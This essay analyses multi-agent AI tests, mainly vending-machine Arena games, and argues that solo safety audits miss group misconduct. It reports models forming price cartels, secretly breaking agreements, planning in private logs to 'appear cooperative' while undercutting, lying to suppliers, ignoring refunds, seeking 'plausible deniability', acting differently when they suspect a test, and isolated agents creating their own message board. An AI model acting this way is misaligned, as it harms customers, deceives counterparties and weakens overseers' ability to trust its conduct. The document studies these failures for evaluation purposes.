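Sol broke the agreement quickly, which suggests that it never meant to keep it, though it could have changed its mind once the others accepted. Opus 5's intentions are clearer in a later episode. It offered to stop the price cutting, but wrote in its private log that it planned to appear cooperative and keep undercutting on the products with the highest margins.

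### Partners and victims

Andon Labs counted 11 price agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5's partners therefore had little reason to trust it, but the counts don't measure how often each model broke the agreements it made. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, so it may have had more agreements to break. A count of zero also wouldn't distinguish a model that refused every offer from one that joined a cartel and kept to it, which would be much worse for customers.

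Kimi K3 finished with the least money, about $3,200, compared with about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. Opus 5 had ended an agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors charged low prices. An agent that holds its price while its partner secretly cuts its own will lose sales, but Kimi K3 may also have run its business less well, so the betrayal may not explain the whole gap.

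Opus 5 also began selling stock wholesale to its competitors without being told to. It offered them bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that accepted would get cheaper stock, but could lose its supply if it stopped following those prices. Fable 5 had planned something similar a month earlier. It wrote of making a profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

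Offers like these make it hard to sort the Arena's relationships into friendly and hostile ones. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the coding agents fought first and made peace afterwards. The vending agents cooperated against their customers while working against each other, and they often used the cooperation to do so. Sol knew from a price agreement exactly which price to undercut. A supply deal would have let Opus 5 or Fable 5 put pressure on the buyer later.

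Not all of this harm to rivals is sabotage. Sol's one-cent price cut took customers from Opus 5, but that is ordinary competition. Opus 5 hid the end of an agreement from Kimi K3, which is less innocent because the gain depended on deception. But Opus 5 was trying to win Kimi K3's customers, and because losing customers damages a business, it is hard to tell whether Opus 5 also intended that damage.

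Opus 5 turned down one price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. But it also proposed that the sellers divide the market by each stocking different products, which the same law can prohibit. The model knew the statute by name, so it probably wasn't just confused about the law.

### Which balance belongs to which test

Opus 5 averaged 11,182 dollars in the solo version of the test, where it had no rivals and no agreements to break. In the Arena, where it competed with other agents, it made about 7,000 dollars and came second. TechRepublic mixes up the two tests when it writes that Opus 5 reached the 11,182-dollar average, a record, in "competitive vending machine operation" while breaking its agreements with rival agents.

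The table gives both balances in dollars for the models in the July games and in the September games described below. Solo figures are averages over five or six runs.

| Model | Solo | Arena | Price agreements in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | about 7,400 | broke two |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | about 7,000 | cartels in all six games, broke 11 |
| Kimi K3 | – | about 3,200 | broke one |
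| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | 10,530 | none |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | 7,930 | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | 8,094 | none |

The mistake matters because it suggests that collusion and betrayal produced the record, when Opus 5 did best in the test where it could do neither. The Arena is harder for every model because the agents share their customers, and all five models with results from both tests earned less there. Opus 5 had the largest drop, at about 37 per cent.

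Refusing refunds didn't win Opus 5 the Arena either. Over six games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. This saved Opus 5 about $108 per game, much less than its losing margin of roughly $400.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page on a widely used tracker of AI progress, also lists solo results, but it copies them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check on them.

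### The September models refuse

Andon Labs tested three newer models in September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. None colluded in the four Arena games they played against one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Two months earlier, Opus 5.5's predecessor had proposed or joined a cartel in every game.

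All three did lie to their suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused, so Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

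The September models had not become honest in general. Grok 4.7 lied to both rivals and suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Developers may have trained the models specifically against price-fixing after a summer of bad publicity, but Andon Labs' results can't confirm this, and they may have changed many other things too.

Opus 5.5's refusals are good evidence about its behavior, because it evidently noticed the opportunity to collude and passed it up. The evidence about GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 is weaker. An agent like Opus 4.8, which accepted offers but made none in its games with Fable 5, would look innocent in a game where nobody proposed anything. Putting GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in an Arena with Fable 5 or Opus 5 would be a harder test. Comparing prices would also help, since sellers who refuse an agreement can still match each other's high prices,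 as Fable 5 planned to do.

The three September balances total about 26,600 dollars, compared with about 17,600 in July. Better models could account for the whole difference, so it doesn't prove that cartels are unprofitable. But agents didn't need to collude to succeed in the Arena. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel, and GPT-5.5 had beaten Fable 5 without one. Some of the agents that tried hardest to collude did poorly.

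### Did the models think it was only a game?

Many of the models wrote that they were in a simulation, which is a serious objection to treating the Arena as evidence about real businesses. People who lie in a bluffing game don't necessarily lie at work, and a model that overcharges customers it takes to be imaginary might not overcharge real ones.

Some of the models' reasoning supports the objection. Fable 5 wrote in one run that it could reasonably skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 treated the existence of a messaging tool as permission to coordinate prices, much as a game player assumes that any legal move is fair. Andon Labs' researchers thought Opus 4.6 behaved as it did partly because it was aware of being in a simulation.

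But early in one run, Fable 5 had also rejected this excuse, ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, while losing money to rivals who kept undercutting it by pennies, it considered proposing a price agreement to one of them, whom it knew as Owen. It was unsure whether this would break competition rules, but decided that the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and that the worst Owen could do was ignore the proposal.

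The run was a simulation on both occasions, so that alone can't explain the change. The pressure on Fable 5's profits had grown, and a human manager under similar pressure might also start looking for a euphemism for price-fixing. Someone who thinks nothing is at stake doesn't normally need deniability, unless they suspect that an examiner is reading.

Fable 5 may have contradicted itself simply because it no longer had access to its earlier statement. A run lasts for thousands of messages, and a model has to condense its history as it goes. If so, it made a new and worse judgement rather than knowingly acting against its earlier one. That would still worry a firm that wanted to leave the agent in charge for a year.

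Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had regarded the simulation as harmless play, it would have had no reason to object to a fictional insurance claim. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what an observer would easily detect, and that quiet price collusion is harder to detect than fraud. That fits the remark about deniability. But training may have made some prohibitions stronger than others, and Andon Labs warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

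Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it wondered what punishment the designers might have programmed. Suspicion of being tested could also partly explain Opus 5.5's thirty refusals. The Arena may therefore overstate how much some models would collude in a real business and understate it for others.

Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, disagrees that bad behaviour is safe as long as the model knows it is in a simulation. He argues that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. TechFeed reports his reply in its account of the July games, which became public days after Anthropic's own audit rated Opus 5 less deceptive than its recent predecessors.

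Petersson is right not to assume that agents can tell a real shop from a simulated one. An agent running a real shop also sees only text, and if it wrongly concluded that the shop was a test, it might treat real customers as imaginary. That possibility gives firms a reason for caution, but his reply doesn't show that the mistake happens, or how often, so the Arena's cartels can't be used to predict what agents will do in real shops.

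Andon Labs is well placed to investigate further because it also runs real vending machines, shops and cafés with AI agents. It could give the same model the same stock, prices and rivals in a simulation and in a real location, and compare how often it tries to collude. It would need to stop any agreement before it cost customers money. A cheaper test would use only simulations but remove the obvious signs of one, such as the automatic reply from management, from half of the games. Andon Labs could then check whether the models in those games wrote less about being in a simulation and whether they colluded less.

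## Whether testing one agent at a time would reveal these failures

Testing one model by itself costs less and is easier to repeat than running a market full of rivals, but how much of the misconduct in these experiments it could have caught depends on the cause. Some models lie to anyone who stands in the way of their profit, and a test with one model and a few simulated suppliers can show this. Other misconduct appears only when a rival provokes it, for instance by proposing a cartel. Sometimes each agent behaves acceptably when tested alone, but the group still produces a bad result.

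### Lies that need no rival

Lying to suppliers is the clearest example of a failure that a solo test can find. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent discount by telling one supplier it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you". But it had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier afterwards. Opus 4.6 also claimed that competing suppliers had quoted it 50 to 80 cents per unit for chips, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation's data. Neither lie required a rival seller in the game.

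Accepting a cartel is different because an agent can do it only after receiving a proposal. In the games that Andon Labs ran, Opus 4.8 accepted Fable 5's cartel proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Without those proposals, Opus 4.8 might have looked as unwilling to collude as GPT-5.5.

A solo test can also reveal provoked conduct if the tester thinks of the provocation. For example, a scripted rival that proposes a cartel would probably have exposed Opus 4.8. But few testers would have scripted a rival that breaks its own price agreement and then asks the management to punish someone else for breaking it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

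### Two sellers that copy each other

A group can fail even when none of its members does anything wrong, as a hypothetical market shows. A seller buys a product at 10 and always charges the lowest rival price it last saw. A tester pairs it with a scripted rival that always charges 11. The seller also charges 11, one step above cost, and passes the test.

If two copies of this seller share a market and both start at 18, each sees the other charging 18 and so charges 18 in every later round. Twelve buyers willing to pay up to 20 would then pay 84 more per round in total than they would at 11. The sellers haven't exchanged messages, made a plan or threatened anyone. They don't favour high prices either, since two copies that started at 11 would have stayed at 11.

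Prices fall if one of the copies is replaced with a seller that always charges one less than its rival's last price, but never less than 11. The new seller cuts its price to 17, the copier matches it a round later, and after 14 rounds both charge 11. The copier's rule is the same as before. Whether it harms buyers depends on the other sellers in the market and the starting prices.

A more thorough solo test would reveal the rule. If the tester tried scripted rivals at 11, 14 and 18, the seller would match each price, and the tester could then work out what two copies would do. But a tester who saw the seller charge 18 when its rival charged 18 would have no obvious reason to fail it, because any shop may match a competitor's public price.

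The calculation is easy to do on paper only because the rule fits in one line. A language model's response to a price of 18 can depend on the last hundred rounds, its notes and the wording of its prompt. Nobody can work out from a few solo tests how two such sellers would respond to each other over a year, so the tester has to run them together.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic saw something similar when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that contacted the system about 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

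That is about 20,500 requests for every accepted job. A small number of agents can produce such a total. A program that sends 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so 22 such programs would reach 2.4 million in about an hour.

On an otherwise idle system, one of these programs would be wasteful but would probably get its job accepted quickly, so it would pass a test that checked only whether the job ran. An engineer reading the code might object to 30 requests a second, so a careful review of one agent could have found the problem. That review couldn't have shown how many other agents would do the same thing at the same time.

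The figure of 117 is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood. If the limit was 120, the agents wasted many requests but lost little work, but if it was 10,000, they almost brought the system to a halt.

This did not require any agent to intend to harm the others. Once the others are asking 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a minute will rarely get a turn, so each has a reason to keep asking that often even if all of them would be better off asking less. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, but says this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Such a forum would be a poor idea for competing sellers, who might use it to agree on prices.

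An evaluation meant to keep its agents apart can accidentally become a group experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that should have been isolated set up and used their own message board. According to METR, they reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone.

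### What a scripted partner shows and hides

Testing an agent with a scripted partner can reveal only the failures that the script can trigger. An experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is a good, though unintended, example. It tests whether agents help each other when helping has no downside for them.

The researchers spread 100 pieces of information among ten copies of one model. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. In each of 20 rounds, an agent could ask for pieces, send pieces it held, and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. It kept a copy of anything it sent. A public directory showed who held what. They told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system, although each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

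The best approach is for an agent to ask for everything it needs, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17 per cent as many), while the smaller and less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with 79 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. In one version, software answered every request correctly, so an agent only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. In the other, software made all the requests, and the agents had to decide whether to answer them. The table shows the share of the 204 tasks that four of the eight models completed in each version.

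| Model | Agents do everything | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |

A tester would have rated o3 nearly perfect if its scripted partners were always helpful, but would have seen the problem at once if they asked o3 for help. Both scripts are reasonable, and a tester who used only one could not have known the result of the other.

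The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly at cooperating, since they did well when they didn't have to help anyone. For o3, private reasoning supports this, as 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts contained explicit withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game involved no buying or selling.

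Another o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents kept any piece they sent, so this one seems to have misunderstood the rules. Yadav and colleagues attribute the withholding to deliberate strategy and rule out misunderstanding, which seems too confident given that remark.

The result for o3-mini is stranger, because output fell from 50 per cent to 17 per cent when software took over the asking, which should have made the work easier. When the agents did everything themselves, they answered about 95 per cent of the requests they received. Simple unwillingness to help can't explain the drop, and the script changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure. The software sent requests every round to the listed holders of each missing piece, so the agents may have had more requests than they could handle, or they may have taken automatic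 requests less seriously than requests from a colleague.

"Sabotage", Yadav and colleagues' term for the withholding, fits badly because an agent that holds on to information to trade it isn't trying to damage anyone's work, even though the work suffers. When the researchers paid senders 1,000 simulated dollars for each piece of information they shared, just a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled and reached about half of the maximum.

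These are 2025 models, each playing only with copies of itself in five runs per version, so the results are weak evidence about current products. General ability was a poor guide to how these agents treated each other. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a common measure of ability was only 0.16, though a sample this small could easily miss a much stronger relationship.

Scripted rivals have the same weakness in pricing tests. Keppo and colleagues' agent barely raised prices alongside a fixed pricing program but raised them substantially alongside a copy of itself, so a test against that program alone would have missed most of the problem. But Bichler's Gemini agent reached the maximum price alongside a fixed rule, so a test with a scripted rival can also reveal the worst result.

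Scripted agents work better when the tester knows exactly which trait to look for. Gullibility does its damage in groups, but Anthropic needed only one real agent to test whether a model notices that a source is lying. The agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and because the reports overlapped, an attentive agent could catch it contradicting the others. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

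A script might also provoke sabotage. The three coding agents started fighting because somebody kept undoing their work, and a program that restored the old Python backend every ten minutes would undo a single agent's work in the same way. The tester could see whether the agent looked for the cause, asked a human, or started shutting down processes and disabling accounts. This test of how a fight begins would be easy to run, and developers ought to run it.

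A program that kept restoring the old version would be a bad test of how a fight ends, because it would never read an apology or offer one. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in almost all of their episodes, often after locking one another out. Against the program, the same model might lock it out and have no chance to reach a truce. A solo test can therefore make a model look worse than it would be among other agents, as well as better.

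### Opus 5 in its audit and in the Arena

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Next Web reported the company's claim that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour ever recorded in its automated safety audit. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* gives the model's overall score for misaligned behaviour as 2.3, the lowest of Anthropic's recent models. In July's Arena games, however, the model proposed or joined a cartel every time and broke 11 price agreements.

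In the audit described in Anthropic's system card, an investigator model tried to draw out bad behaviour from Opus 5. It ran about 1,600 scenarios twice, for about 3,200 sessions. The investigator could write Opus 5's instructions, play the user, and invent the results of Opus 5's actions, although some sessions used real computers cut off from the outside world. A second model, Mythos 5, then scored Opus 5's behaviour on several dozen measures. On those where lower is better, 10 was the worst possible score.

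One of these measures, "user deception", covers unprompted, intentional deception of human users, and Opus 5 improved a great deal on it. But the user in the Arena would be whoever owns the vending machine, and none of the reported misconduct involved lying to the owner. Opus 5 deceived its rivals, and TechRepublic reports that it also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It ignored customers who were owed refunds, though according to TechFeed it didn't falsely promise to pay them, which Opus 4.6 had done.

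A model can be honest with its user and still lie to others on the user's behalf. A firm that reads that a model has the "lowest rate of deceptive behaviour" may expect it to tell the firm's suppliers the truth, but a low measured rate of deceiving users does not justify that expectation.

The difference in definitions is only part of the explanation. The audit also has a broad measure of misaligned behaviour, which includes undesirable things a model does on its own initiative. Forming a cartel or lying to a supplier could count under that measure if a scenario gave Opus 5 the opportunity.

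But this measure is an average over all the scenarios, which range from requests for help with weapons to routine office work, so a model can behave very badly in one kind of situation without much effect on the overall score. If 16 of the 1,600 scenarios had put Opus 5 in a market with rivals, and it had scored 7 points worse in those than in the rest, its average would have been only 0.07 points worse. Anthropic also warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret.

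The Arena also put the model under different pressure. TechFeed contrasts the standard audit with a test that combines a profit motive, rivals and weak supervision. An investigator can pretend to be a rival seller, but its job is to probe the model and it has no bank balance to protect, so it has little reason to undercut the model's price by one cent and then complain to the management.

Anthropic says its audit scores are mainly useful for comparing models, but the audit and the Arena seem to give conflicting results for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The audit rates Opus 5 as better aligned. In the Arena, however, Opus 5 proposed some of its cartels itself, while Opus 4.8 only accepted Fable 5's proposals, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Opus 5 were the more honest model.

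The results may not conflict, because the two models faced different opponents. Opus 5's included Sol, which broke its own price floor straight away. Andon Labs could check this by running Opus 4.8 in Opus 5's place against Sol and Kimi K3. If Opus 4.8 colluded less than Opus 5 had, the audit would have missed a real regression. If it colluded just as much, the difference would probably be due to the opponents.

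Anthropic knew that the audit barely covered groups of agents. It had asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the assessment, and the review recommended acknowledging this limitation. The review gave the example that Opus 5, when directing other agents, might pass their claims on to the user without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said that it planned to include settings with several agents in future.

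More group tests would address only part of the problem. Anthropic could measure lies to suppliers with its existing audit by adding scenarios in which the investigator plays a supplier and reporting those results separately. The broken price agreements are harder to reproduce that way because they developed over weeks of dealing with rivals who were also cheating.

### The same models alone and together

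To measure what solo tests miss, researchers would have to give a model the same task alone and in a group and compare its conduct. None of the coding, auction or vending experiments did this for sabotage or collusion. Keppo and colleagues' pricing results come closest, because the same agent faced a fixed program in one version and a copy of itself in another. But they were studying how differences between sellers affect prices, and didn't check whether a solo safety test would have predicted the outcome.

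Andon Labs already has much of the data needed for such a comparison, since the solo vending test and the Arena involve the same kind of business. An agent can't form a cartel without competitors, but in both versions it can lie to suppliers and ignore refunds. If Andon Labs reported the share of supplier negotiations containing a lie in each version, readers could see whether competition makes a model less honest. Comparing bank balances wouldn't be enough to tell, because sharing customers with rivals lowers an honest agent's earnings too.

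Anthropic did make a matched comparison on a different question, whether a group can find the right answer when its members hold different facts. Four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts together pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. For comparison, Anthropic gave all the facts to a single agent, which decided alone.

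Agents that decided alone were right almost every time, whichever model they ran on. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent. Those groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts all the agents shared pointed to the wrong choice. Each model ran in 400 group episodes, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

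These models looked equally good when tested alone, but in groups the best was right more than twice as often as any of the others. This is the strongest evidence so far that solo scores can hide large differences between groups. However, it concerns mistakes rather than misconduct. An agent that fails to mention a fact in a discussion isn't colluding, and a similar comparison for price-fixing could turn out differently.

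### What a test of several agents should measure

A tester who puts agents together can still miss these failures by looking at the wrong thing. It is useful to compare the two price copiers with Opus 5, which offered to stop a round of price cuts while planning to continue them.

| What the tester examines | The price copiers | Opus 5's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | none | a proposal to stop cutting prices |
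| Private reasoning | match the lowest price | appear cooperative and keep undercutting |
| One seller's prices | the same as its rival's last price | further cuts, if it followed its plan |
| What buyers pay | 18 instead of 11 | less than if it had kept its word |

Messages alone would be misleading in both cases. The copiers send none, so they look like honest competitors. Opus 5 appears from its messages to be trying to end a price war, but its aim is to get its rivals to stop fighting back. Its private reasoning reveals this plan, but a company that rents a model may not be able to read all of that reasoning.

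Market outcomes reveal the copiers but not Opus 5's cheating, which benefits buyers. That might satisfy someone who cares only about buyers, but it would not satisfy a firm whose own agent had signed the agreement with Opus 5. Prices can also wrongly suggest collusion, as when Opus 4.8 charged too much for Coke without colluding with anyone. A tester therefore needs to record both what the agents did and who gained or lost by it.

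The choice of measure matters even when no agent is cheating. Anthropic had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game and counted how many of their proposed changes ended up in the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but largely by keeping to their own files, so the result is weak evidence of teamwork. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared code widely and got most of its changes accepted.

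The same experiment shows that testing a small group of agents may not show how a large one will behave. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of accepted changes fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were settled.

Testers also have to decide which models to put together. Groups of copies are realistic if most firms in a market rent the same popular model. Otherwise mixed groups are more realistic, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If ten models are available, a developer testing its own model in groups of three has 55 possible line-ups. At ten games each, that makes 550 games, compared with perhaps ten for a solo test.

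A developer could save most of that expense by using solo tests to find its model's weak points and then running a few groups chosen to test them. One group might include a model known to propose cartels, such as Fable 5, and another might include one known to break them. Using the same opponents for every new model would make results comparable, unlike in the Arena, where the line-ups change. The opponents would have to change eventually, or developers might train their models to behave well only with those opponents.

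When a group goes wrong, the technique used by Yadav and colleagues can help explain why. A tester could replace one seller with a program that always undercuts, or have software refuse every cartel proposal, and see whether prices fall. The odd result for o3-mini suggests watching the real agents together first, so that the tester can tell when the program itself has changed their behaviour.

None of this helps a firm that can't get access to the agents its own will meet. Reid and colleagues list testing several agents together as one of the gaps that must be filled for their proposed controls to work, and point out that failures between organisations can fall outside any one organisation's controls. A company can test its own agents together, but a shop selling through a shared marketplace has no right to use its competitors' agents in a trial. The marketplace's operator could run the trial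 instead and require sellers to take part before they can join.
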